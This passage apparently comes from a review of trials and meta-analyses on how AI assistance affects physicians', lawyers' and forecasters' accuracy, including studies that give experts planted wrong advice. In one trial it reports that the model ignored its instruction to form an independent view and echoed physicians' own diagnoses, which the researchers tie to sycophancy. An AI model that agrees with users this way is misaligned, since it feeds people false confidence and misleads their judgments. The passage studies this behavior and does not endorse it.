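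The trial randomized who played the patient. Half the physicians saw a white man and half saw a Black woman, because the researchers also wanted to know whether AI advice would worsen racial or gender bias. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% in the first group and from 63% to 80% in the second, about 18 points in each, so the advice didn't widen the gap between them.

Much of the gain came from the first question, on how urgently to act. Only 12% of the physicians initially chose the right answer, a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department. Most (62%) preferred a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have prescribed a daily baby aspirin and seen the patient again in a week.

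These physicians were willing to take a model's advice over their own first answer. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because no group reconsidered without advice. The trial also used only one case, and GPT-4 had an advantage on it. This version couldn't read images, so the researchers described the heart tracing to it in words, including a subtle abnormality that some physicians seem to have missed on the tracing. Goh, Bunning and colleagues doubt that this changed the result, because the patient's risk score would have fallen in the same category either way.

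In May 2024 the researchers put the same question to a newer version of ChatGPT, which sometimes recommended the stress test. That was the most common mistake, and physicians who got that reply would have received support for it.

### Physician first or model first

A better-designed tool might help physicians more than a plain chatbot does. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 70 physicians between December 2024 and January 2025. The tool was GPT-4, customized with written instructions rather than further training. The physician and the model each analyzed the case. The system then combined the two analyses in a table that marked agreements and disagreements and included a critique of each proposed diagnosis. The physician could discuss any of it with the model.

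The study used the same six cases and scoring as the 2023 diagnostic trial. The researchers randomly assigned 27 physicians to see the model's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first with the usual resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and decided what to revise.

Physicians who saw the model's view first averaged 85%, and those who saw it second finished at 82%, compared with a baseline of 75%. No separate group worked without AI, so the baseline is the average of the first answers given by the 43 physicians who saw the model second. Their 6.8-point gain is therefore a before-and-after difference that includes any benefit from a second look. The 9.9-point gain for the model-first group is more reliable because it compares two randomly assigned groups of physicians.

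The order made little difference to the total score. The model-first group led by 3 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from 1.7 behind to 7.6 ahead, and the trial was large enough to detect only a gap of about 10. The difference was clearer on the final diagnosis and next steps, which carry 4 of the rubric's 19 points, where the model-first group led by 8.9 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1 to 16.

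The advantage of seeing the model's answer first depends on the model being good. On these cases the model alone averaged between 87% and 90%, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, so physicians usually gained when it drew them toward its answer. The same influence would do harm if the model were often wrong, which is why other trials plant errors in the advice. Even with this model, when physicians answered first and then consulted it, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases, though they rose in 52.

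The physicians' answers also influenced the model. It was instructed to ignore what the physician had written and form its own view, but it didn't always. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases, half from each group. The model's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's own in 48% of cases where the physician had gone first, and in 3% of cases where the model had gone first. They connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

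The overlap is a problem for anyone who wants a second opinion. A physician who sees the model repeat a diagnosis from her own notes may fall into the correlation neglect described earlier. In the two groups, 96% and 97% of physicians said the recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses, and some of that confidence may have come from seeing their own diagnoses repeated.

Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design with the improvement over the 2023 trial, because GPT-4 alone had about the same median score in both (89.5%, against 92% in 2023). But a facilitator also showed every participant how to paste the whole case into the system, which many physicians in 2023 had not done. The later participants were also more used to such tools, with 39% using them weekly, against 16% in 2023. A third group given ordinary ChatGPT and the same demonstration would have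 shown how much the design itself added.

### GPT-5 and kidney disease

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, a much later model. The 97 participants came from nine countries, though most worked in France, and three-quarters were kidney specialists. They diagnosed up to ten difficult cases in their own words. A random group of 53 gave a first answer, read a suggestion that GPT-5 had produced in advance, and could then revise their answer. The other 44 worked without AI.

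| Kidney cases | Correct diagnosis among top three |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 37.2% |
| Physicians with GPT-5, before its suggestion | 25.4% |
| Physicians with GPT-5, after its suggestion | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 77.1% |

These percentages count correct diagnoses, unlike the 2023 diagnostic score. Physicians who used GPT-5 scored about 20 percentage points higher than those without AI, but about 20 points lower than GPT-5 alone.

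The assisted group's first answers scored about 12 points lower than the answers of physicians who expected no help. Random assignment should have made the two groups about equal in skill, so the gap may come partly from chance and partly from people putting less work into a first draft when they know advice is coming. GPT-5 added 32 points when measured from those first answers, but 20 when measured against the physicians who expected no help. Weak first answers could inflate the measured benefit in any before-and-after trial. This doesn't seem to have affected Everett and colleagues' trial much. The first answers there averaged 75%, almost the same as the scores of the 2023 physicians who expected no AI help.

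GPT-5's suggestions were fixed in advance, so the results did not depend on the physicians' prompting skill, and the trial could measure how often they took good advice. In 178 instances, a physician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The physicians corrected their answers in 85 of these (48%).

Bentegeac and colleagues report that only 1 of 69 correct first answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion from GPT-5. But the 69 appear to be all the correct first answers, including those where GPT-5 agreed, so the trial does not clearly show how often physicians gave in to bad advice. They also had few chances to do so, because GPT-5 was right on 77% of cases.

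Trials in other settings have also found gains. Bentegeac and colleagues cite one by Qazi and others in a lower-middle-income country, where physicians with a language model scored 71.4% and those without one scored 42.6%. They had first taken a course on using AI, so the trial can't separate the effect of the course from that of the model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) found a benefit for medical students, who probably have more to gain than specialists.

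### Why so much accuracy went unused

The four trials that scored the model alone differed widely in how much of the gap between the model and unassisted physicians closed when physicians had the model. The table compares physicians' gain from having the model with the size of that gap.

| Trial | Gain with the model | Model's own lead | Share of the lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 | 2 points | 16 points | about an eighth |
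| Management, GPT-4 | 6.5 points | 7.3 points | about nine-tenths |
| Custom GPT-4, model first | 9.9 points | 12 to 15 points | two-thirds to four-fifths |
| Custom GPT-4, model second | 6.8 points | 12 to 15 points | about half |
| Kidney disease, GPT-5 | 20 points | 40 points | about half |

The shares are rough estimates, because the model-alone scores come from few answers and the tasks differ. Still, the 2023 diagnostic trial is the most extreme case.

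#### Using the model like a search engine

Jonathan Chen, one of the trial's authors, read the chat logs and told the Star that physicians had treated GPT-4 like a search engine, asking, for example, whether cirrhosis is a risk factor for cancer. He said only a fraction realized that they could paste in the whole case and ask for a full answer. The Star gives no count, so this is an informed impression.

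Other evidence is loosely consistent with the idea that familiarity with language models helps physicians use them. In the diagnostic trial, physicians who used language models more than once a month gained 5 points from GPT-4, while those who used them less gained nothing, but the groups were far too small to show a real difference. Everett and colleagues' participants, who had watched someone paste a case into the model, did much better.

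Poor prompting can't explain every gap, however. Physicians in the kidney trial never had to write a prompt, yet with GPT-5's help they closed only half of its lead over them. In the management trial, physicians with only basic instruction did about as well as GPT-4 with a prompt the researchers had written.

#### Holding on to a first diagnosis

Adam Rodman, another author of the 2023 trial, also went through the logs and concluded that physicians didn't listen when GPT-4 disagreed with them. Laura Zwaan, who studies diagnostic error at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and took no part in the trial, told the newspaper that people are generally overconfident when they think they are right. But the trial didn't record what the physicians believed before they opened the chatbot, so it can't show how often they stuck with their first idea.

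Everett and colleagues' trial comes closer to a test because it compared physicians who answered before consulting the model with those who consulted it first. If committing to an answer locked physicians in, those who answered first should have finished well behind. They did on the final diagnosis and next steps, but the difference in overall score was small and uncertain. The chest-pain trial counts against a strong version of the idea, since many physicians there changed their first answer after reading the model's.

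#### Distrust

Physicians doubted diagnostic software long before ChatGPT. In the 1970s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh began building INTERNIST-1, which eventually covered more than 500 diseases and did well on published cases. Entering a patient's details took more than an hour, and hospitals never adopted the program widely. Rodman says ease of use wasn't enough for the programs that followed, and that doctors also had to trust them.

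Language models are easy to use, so trust might now be the main obstacle. In the kidney trial, 93 correct suggestions failed to fix a wrong answer. This is the best evidence that physicians ignore good advice, but it is weaker evidence of why they do. A physician may ignore a correct suggestion because she distrusts the machine, is sure of herself, or can't tell which of two plausible diagnoses is better. Bentegeac and colleagues lean toward the last explanation, and also cite interviews in which physicians described checking a chatbot's output against what they already knew.

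Physicians' stated attitudes don't suggest that they distrusted AI. In the kidney trial, those who had reported more confidence in AI did not benefit detectably more, though the trial was too small to rule out a difference. In Everett and colleagues' trial, about 95% said they would use the system in their daily work, but people who volunteer for a study of AI probably like it more than most. Researchers could test distrust directly by giving physicians identical advice and telling some of them that it came from a colleague, but none of these trials did that.

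Telling physicians to trust the model more would not be a safe remedy. A physician who checks advice against her own knowledge will sometimes reject a correct diagnosis that she doesn't recognize, but checking also protects her when the model is wrong. Whether she should check less depends on how often the model is right on her own cases, which she seldom knows.

### Real patients

In every trial described so far, physicians read a prepared case or watched an actor. Randomized trials of language models in real care are much rarer. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a systematic review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models, of which only 19 were randomized trials using real-world data. The review also found that models beat humans less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

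*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the large trials, run in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The participants were clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and deliver much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to use a system built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and 51 to work without it. The system read each record as the officer typed and, without being asked, showed advice with a green, yellow or red signal.

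The trial enrolled 9,691 patients over three months in 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the system and 2.0% of the others. But after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the assisted group. Neither result shows a clear effect. The plausible range is from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

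The officers' written records did improve. In a sample of 2,000 visits, officers with the system had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, and a similar advantage in their treatment plans. Agweyu and colleagues take this as evidence of better care. But the software let officers copy its suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may come from text the model wrote. A good record can also describe a plan that the patient didn't need or didn't follow.

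The evidence from real patients is stronger for tools that read images instead of text. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI support raised breast-cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 screened. He contrasts this with the null result of the 2023 diagnostic trial, which he calls the only randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis. The kidney trial and Everett and colleagues' trial are counterexamples to that claim, and both found gains, though on written cases.

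Judgment is hard to measure in a primary-care trial. Agweyu and colleagues planned theirs to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, and later simulations suggested that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. About 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, so even a marked improvement in the officers' decisions could have lowered the failure rate by at most about 2 percentage points.

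## Lawyers, forecasters and other professionals, and the pooled results

Language models have also helped law students, customer-support agents and members of the public who were asked to predict events. Most of these studies graded the quality of the work or measured its speed, but the forecasting studies could check predictions against what happened. In pooled results from hundreds of experiments, people with an AI usually do better than people without one. On average, though, they do worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

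### Legal work

Early research on AI and law mostly used examinations. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) cites two such studies. In one, ChatGPT alone averaged a C+ on four real exams at the University of Minnesota Law School. In the other, by Jonathan Choi and Daniel Schwarcz, students were given GPT-4 for exam questions, and its effect on their scores depended heavily on how good they already were. But the groups with and without GPT-4 were imperfectly matched, so some of the difference in their scores may have come from the students.

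In the summer of 2023, Choi and colleagues ran a randomized trial with tasks closer to a junior lawyer's work. Sixty students at the same school drafted a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit), a contract, a section of an employee handbook and a memo to a client. After several hours of training, they did some of these tasks with GPT-4 and some without. The graders did not know which drafts were written with GPT-4.

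GPT-4 changed the average grade on the four tasks by +0.17, +0.24, +0.07 and −0.07, where one point is a full letter grade, and cut the time taken by 24%, 32%, 21% and 12%. If the results are in the order the paper lists the tasks, the client memo, which is the closest of the four to a judgment task, had the slight drop in quality and the smallest time saving.

Choi and colleagues expected later tools to do better, and a second trial supports that expectation. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and others tested two newer products. Vincent AI uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of legal documents and passes relevant material to the model, making it less likely to invent cases. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, meaning that it worked through intermediate steps before answering. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 students from the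 universities of Michigan and Minnesota each did six tasks, two with Vincent AI, two with o1-preview and two without AI. Working lawyers helped to develop the tasks, which included writing to a client and analyzing a complaint.

Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. The researchers call this a marked contrast with earlier findings on models like GPT-4, in an abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution's *New results on AI and lawyer productivity* (2025). But the comparison is between separate experiments, with different tasks and partly different schools. No group in the second trial used GPT-4, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better tools. The trial also had no condition in which a model worked alone.

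A later trial by Schwarcz and others involved about 100 law students. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI raised overall performance by nearly 60%, and that using it early in the work did not weaken students' later grasp of the legal principles. Schwarcz credits AI with helping the students understand the governing law. The 60% is a relative gain, so its meaning depends on the grading scale and how low the unassisted grades were.

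All of these participants were students. The best evidence on practicing lawyers is a three-month field experiment by Autor and others, described by Riva and colleagues, in which 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms took part. It tested an AI assistant built for drafting patents. The assistant improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts. After three months, the researchers gave everyone an unassisted task, marking up a document with corrections. Senior lawyers who had used the assistant did better on this task than seniors who hadn't, but juniors who had used it did no better on average. The study is still a working paper and covers one narrow specialty.

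### Forecasting

Forecasting questions avoid two problems that affect tests on written cases. Nobody knows the answer in advance, so a model can't have memorized it during training, and researchers can learn the correct answer by waiting.

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) analyzed forecasts by 991 members of the public recruited through the research site Prolific. On November 21, 2023, participants predicted six quantities for the end of the year, including the dollar-ruble exchange rate, the number of commercial flights in operation, and the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea during December. Participants earned $5, and a few of the most accurate won $100 more.

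Everyone had a chat assistant, and random assignment decided which one:

- One group had GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster, the term for people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. It was to start from how often similar events had happened, adjust for the case at hand and state its uncertainty.
- Another group had the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect those past frequencies.
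- The control group had DaVinci-003, an older and weaker model, with instructions to give no forecasts.

Schoenegger and colleagues measured how far each forecast was from the actual figure, then put the six questions on a common scale. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecasting assistant (24% lower) and 0.64 with the biased one (28% lower).

Oddly, the biased assistant helped as much as the superforecasting one. When the researchers asked both assistants directly for forecasts, the biased one was further from the truth on all six questions. For example, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the superforecasting assistant.

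One question, which asked for the total computing power of the Bitcoin network, partly explains the puzzle. Some participants seem to have given the price of a bitcoin instead, a far smaller number. The biased assistant led people to much higher answers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the superforecasting assistant reduced error by 41% and the biased one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues removed the question after seeing the data, so they present these figures as exploratory.

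The biased assistant helped even then. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that discussing a forecast with a model willing to give numbers made people think harder. A simpler explanation is that most people don't know even roughly how many commercial flights operate in a day. The biased assistant's estimate was 46% too high, but that may be much better than a blind guess. Someone who already knew the rough figure would gain far less from such an assistant, and might make a worse forecast with it.

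The trial is also weaker evidence for assistance than it first appears, because nobody worked without a model. The 24% and 28% are improvements over a weaker chatbot that would not discuss forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant might make people less accurate than they would be with no model, though they think this unlikely.

#### A shared assistant and the average of a group

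Organizations often combine many people's forecasts because errors in different directions partly cancel out. An assistant that pushes everyone the same way could weaken this effect. Schoenegger and colleagues tested this by taking the median (middle) forecast in each group. Across all six questions, neither assistant made the median less accurate than the control group's.

Without the Bitcoin question, the median forecast's error was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.28 with the biased one. The biased assistant nearly doubled the median's error even though it improved the average person's forecast on the same five questions. This result is exploratory and rests on five questions, but it shows how assistance can improve individual forecasts while making a team's combined judgment worse.

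The models in this study are now old. Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting with chess, where people could improve on a computer's play for about a decade after 1994, until the machines became too strong. They expect the human contribution to forecasting to disappear too if models surpass people at most of the required skills.

### Does assistance narrow or widen skill gaps?

BCG's weaker consultants appeared to gain most from GPT-4 on the shoe-launch task, and many other studies suggest the same pattern. Schoenegger and colleagues list studies of customer-support agents, creative writers, office workers writing memos, programmers and the law students taking exams. In Choi and colleagues' trial, the least skilled students gained most in quality on the tasks where GPT-4 helped, but fast and slow workers saved about the same amount of time.

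The customer-support study is the largest of these. As Riva and colleagues describe it, a company gave 5,172 agents an AI assistant at different times, and the number of problems they solved per hour rose by 15% on average. The least skilled and least experienced agents gained 30%. The most skilled worked only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. The assistant was trained on text from the company's best agents, so it may have spread their methods to the others.

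Otis and colleagues found the reverse among Kenyan small-business owners: stronger owners did better with the assistant and weaker ones did worse. The forecasting experiment found no difference by skill. In their review of many such experiments, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that novices tend to gain more on simple tasks and that the evidence on complex tasks is mixed.

Copying explains much of the narrowing between weaker and stronger performers. Suppose a model is right on 70% of cases, and two people working alone are right on 50% and 80%. If both submit the model's answers unchanged, the weaker person gains 20 points and the stronger one loses 10, so they score the same although neither has learned anything. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call this "passive pasting" and see it as closer to automation than to learning. Copying is also consistent with the patent lawyers' results,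 since the juniors' larger gains disappeared when the assistant was taken away.

Copying a better model's work would not have hurt the weaker Kenyan owners, so they must have acted on advice that was worse than their own plans. A chatbot may give an owner several plausible suggestions, and the owner has to decide which ones suit the shop. Choosing well takes business skill, so the owners who most needed advice may have been the worst at choosing among it. If so, assistance narrows the gap between weaker and stronger users when the model's output can go straight into the finished work, and widens it when the user has to judge the output first.

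The studies also differ in how well they measured skill. Schoenegger and colleagues sorted forecasters by their answers to three short questions and their guesses at other people's answers. In the control group, the half rated more skilled was only slightly more accurate on the main questions, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. A measure that hardly separates good forecasters from bad ones can't show which gained more, so this experiment is weak evidence against either side.

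Riva and colleagues cite an evaluation with a similar problem. Professionals did tasks from their occupations with AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step work. The most skilled quarter of workers outperformed the agent alone in 74% of comparisons, and the least skilled quarter did so in 27%. But the evaluators judged skill from these same results, so there would be some gap even if everyone were equally able.

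### What the 2024 meta-analysis pooled

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into an average. The best-known one on this subject is the 2024 paper by Vaccaro and colleagues, the source of the hotel-review and bird examples. They searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers, and those 74 contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

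Some of these experiments measured accuracy, others graded quality, and others counted errors. To put them on one scale, researchers convert each result into an effect size, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the spread of individual scores. Vaccaro and colleagues used a version called Hedges' *g*, which is unrelated to the *g* of the break-even formula:

Hedges' *g* = *J* × (average with the AI − average of the baseline) / standard deviation

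The standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary around their average. *J* is a correction factor slightly below 1, used because small experiments otherwise exaggerate the effect. If people with an AI average 70%, people without one average 65% and the standard deviation is 10 points, Hedges' *g* is just under 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 means the average assisted person scored higher than about 69% of unassisted people.

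An effect size doesn't show how many more answers were right, because it also depends on how much the participants' scores vary. If the scores were more alike, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same 5-point gain would produce an effect of almost 1.

| 2024 meta-analysis | Comparisons | Combination against the person alone | Combination against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | +0.64 | −0.23 |
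| AI better alone | 249 | +0.74 | −0.54 |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.40 | +0.46 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | +0.65 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.52 | +0.19 |

On average, then, the experiments found augmentation of a medium to large size, but no synergy.

#### Why the combination fell short

The AI alone scored higher than the person alone in about two-thirds of the comparisons. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. A person who is less accurate than the AI can improve on its output only by correcting more errors than the person introduces.

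This is hard because a good AI makes few errors to correct. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases. If a person corrects 10 of its 20 errors but replaces 15 of its 80 right answers with wrong ones, the score falls to 75, even though she rejected fewer than one in five of the right answers. The physicians who used GPT-5 in the kidney trial were in this position.

When people were better than the AI, using it improved their scores over working unassisted, with an effect size of 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that simply averaging the person's and the AI's abilities couldn't produce this gain, because an average never exceeds the higher of the two. People must have been using the AI selectively.

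Part of the shortfall may come from how the baseline is chosen. When a person and an AI are about equally good, the one that scores higher in a given experiment was probably a little lucky, so using the higher score as the baseline sets it slightly too high. This can't explain the large loss of 0.54 when the AI was better, but it may add to the overall loss of 0.23.

The results behind the averages also vary widely. About 98% of the variation in the synergy figures reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance from testing small groups. Among the 315 comparisons that scored decisions by accuracy, the combination beat the better partner alone in 140, or 44%. The meta-analysis is therefore a poor basis for predicting how a particular combination will perform, which is a reason to test each one before adopting it.

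#### Decisions and creation

Vaccaro and colleagues counted a task as a decision if people chose from fixed options or gave a number, and as creation if the answer was open-ended. Combining people and AI produced a loss on decisions and a gain on creation. The gain of 0.19 could be due to chance because it rests on 34 comparisons, but chance does not easily explain the difference between the two kinds of task.

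Their explanation is that creative work divides naturally into parts. Someone writing a report can supply the insight and leave the routine passages to the AI. But in most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose between the two decisions, so the work was not divided according to what each does best.

Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the work in advance. In one, physical therapists gave feedback to an AI on the features it had used to assess a patient, and the AI then made a new assessment. The therapists alone were right 75% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the combination 93%. In another, an AI classified the images on which it predicted it would do better than a person and passed on the rest. Together they scored 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In the third,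 people edited summaries written by an AI, and people working alone did best. Three experiments are too few to establish that dividing the work is the solution.

The difference between creation and decision tasks may also reflect whether the person or the AI was stronger. On creation tasks, the combination beat the AI alone by 1.07 and the person alone by 0.52. On decision tasks, it beat the AI by only 0.22 and the person by 0.65. Combinations did well whenever the person was stronger, and people seem to have been better than the AI of the time at creation tasks and worse at decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed each factor separately, so their results can't show whether combinations do better on creation tasks for any other reason.

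Most of the AI systems in this meta-analysis were not language models. Many classified images or made predictions from data, and in 65 of the comparisons researchers only simulated an AI. The search for studies ended about three months after GPT-4 appeared, so the analysis provides little direct evidence about chatbots that write page-long arguments.

### The 2026 update on generative AI

*AutoAnalysis*, a review of generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues, adds new studies as they appear. The October 26, 2026 release pools results from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in their earlier set.

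| | 2024, mostly older AI | 2026, generative AI only |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The pattern is the same with much newer AI. The two synergy estimates don't show that human-AI combinations have become worse, because their plausible ranges overlap widely (−0.39 to −0.07 and −0.52 to −0.18) and removing unusual experiments reduces the 2026 loss to 0.20. But the update shows no sign of the improvement that the 2024 paper cautiously reported, from an average synergy of −0.56 in experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 in those from the first half of 2023.

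Generative AI again helped people most when it was better than they were. It outperformed people mainly on decision tasks, and the two performed about equally on creation tasks. Dividing the work between person and AI was associated with better results relative to both the person alone and whichever of them did better alone. People also gained more when the AI explained its output, although explanations had made no detectable difference in 2024. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as hypotheses. Experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in many other ways, and the researchers did not correct for the number of factors they examined.

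AI agents built on OpenAI's models found the papers for the review, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and had an agent built on Anthropic's Claude check another 30. The Claude agent agreed with 90% of the inclusion decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. They call their checks a "sanity check" and say larger independent audits are needed.

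Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people working alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, so the pooled gain of 0.53 may also be too high for this reason. The figure also combines speed, accuracy and creative quality, so a consultant who finishes sooner and a physician who finds the right diagnosis both count as improvements. It therefore doesn't show how much an assistant would help an analyst who is judged on whether the conclusion was correct.

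Neither meta-analysis separates the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong, as the break-even formula requires. To measure the loss from wrong advice, researchers must know, or decide in advance, which advice is wrong.

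## Trials that deliberately give experts wrong advice

When a model is usually right, a trial gives researchers few chances to see how experts handle its mistakes. Some researchers therefore insert wrong advice on purpose and measure how it changes people's answers. Most of these experiments have tested medical staff, though a few have tested soldiers.

Planting errors also lets researchers separate the effect of wrong advice from the difficulty of the case. The cases a model gets wrong on its own may be hard for people too, so if physicians score badly on them, the cause could be either the advice or the cases. A researcher who plants the errors can give two groups the same case, one with right advice and the other with wrong advice. Any difference between the groups beyond chance then comes from the advice.

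The gap between experts' accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice is larger than the loss, *l*, in the break-even formula. Suppose an expert working alone gets *u*% of cases right. Right advice raises this to *u* + *g* and wrong advice lowers it to *u* − *l*, so the gap is *g* + *l*. Measuring *l* separately requires testing people without advice, which several of these experiments did not do.

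### Radiologists and a simulated AI

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Every image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. In fact the researchers had only simulated an AI, and it was not a language model. The suggestions for the first 10 images were all right, to give the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. Sánchez reports how often the radiologists rated the images correctly:

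| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that tested them only with a reliable system could not have known which of them a wrong suggestion would mislead most.

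Nobody rated the images without a suggestion, so each difference in the table is the gain from right suggestions plus the loss from wrong ones (*g* + *l*). If the inexperienced radiologists could have rated 70% of the images correctly alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 50 points, right ones raised it by about 10, and the break-even accuracy was 84%. If they could have rated only 50% correctly alone, the loss and the gain were both about 30 points and the break-even accuracy was 50%.

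Sánchez points out that systems in clinical use give radiologists far fewer wrong suggestions than the 30% in this experiment, so it is a poor guide to the total harm in a real clinic. The effect of the high error rate on the harm from each wrong suggestion is harder to predict. Radiologists who noticed several errors may have become wary, in which case a system that seldom fails might mislead them more often when it does. But no patient's care depended on these ratings, so the radiologists may have checked less carefully than they would at work. The sample was also small, with an average of nine radiologists at each level of experience.

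A smaller study did include unassisted readings. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts that marked suspicious areas. Sánchez reports that on the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The 32-point fall is a true loss because the same readers worked with and without the AI. The AI had marked nothing on these cancers, rather than giving wrong advice, and readers apparently took the absence of a mark as reassurance. The researchers had included an unusually large number of AI errors in the test set, so this study can't show how often such misses happen either.

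Another experiment in Sánchez's review gave physicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels, which suggests that people can over-rely on a human expert just as they do on an AI. Because the advice was wrong, the experiment does not settle whether distrust of machines leads physicians to reject good advice, a question left open by the physician trials with GPT-4 and GPT-5.

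### Physicians with altered ChatGPT answers

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o and conventional resources as they wished. Half the physicians received GPT-4o's recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors for three of the six cases.

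Three physicians graded the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with unchanged recommendations and 73.3% with altered ones, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. For the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18 percentage points. According to MedPath, a site that republishes trial registrations, graders gave 18 points for the best diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable alternative and none for a wrong one, so the 76.1% is a share of points, not of correct diagnoses.

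The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, wrong advice lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where it appeared. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the difference among those who consulted it was roughly 40 points on the flawed cases. Both estimates are rough because physicians who noticed an error may also have rejected some correct recommendations.

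The researchers conclude that erroneous recommendations degrade physicians' performance. Physicians did do worse with them than with correct recommendations, but the trial had no group working without the model, so it does not show that they did worse than they would have alone. In the trial mentioned earlier, also led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, trained physicians scored about 29 points higher with a language model than without one. If the unaltered recommendations helped as much in the 2025 trial, a 28-point fall on the flawed cases would have put physicians about where they would have been without any model. This is only a possibility, since the two trials probably differed in their cases and scoring, but it means the size of any harm relative to working without the model remains unknown.

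The number of participants is also unclear. *Trust or Verify*, the trial's protocol, lists an actual enrollment of 50, but the results include 44. If the other six left for reasons connected with the advice, their absence could affect the findings of a trial this small.

### Studies that measured both the gain and the loss

In a German study, 223 physicians and nurses judged from photographs whether the skin around a wound was macerated (softened and damaged by moisture). They judged some images alone, then others with a correct or incorrect recommendation from image-classification software. Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,338 decisions in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* and found that the odds of a correct judgment were ten times higher with a correct recommendation.

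The result was a tenfold increase in the odds of being right, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education, describes it as a tenfold increase in probability. Someone with a 40% chance of being right has odds of 40 to 60, and multiplying those odds by ten gives a probability of 87%. A tenfold increase in probability would be impossible for anyone who already got more than one case in ten right.

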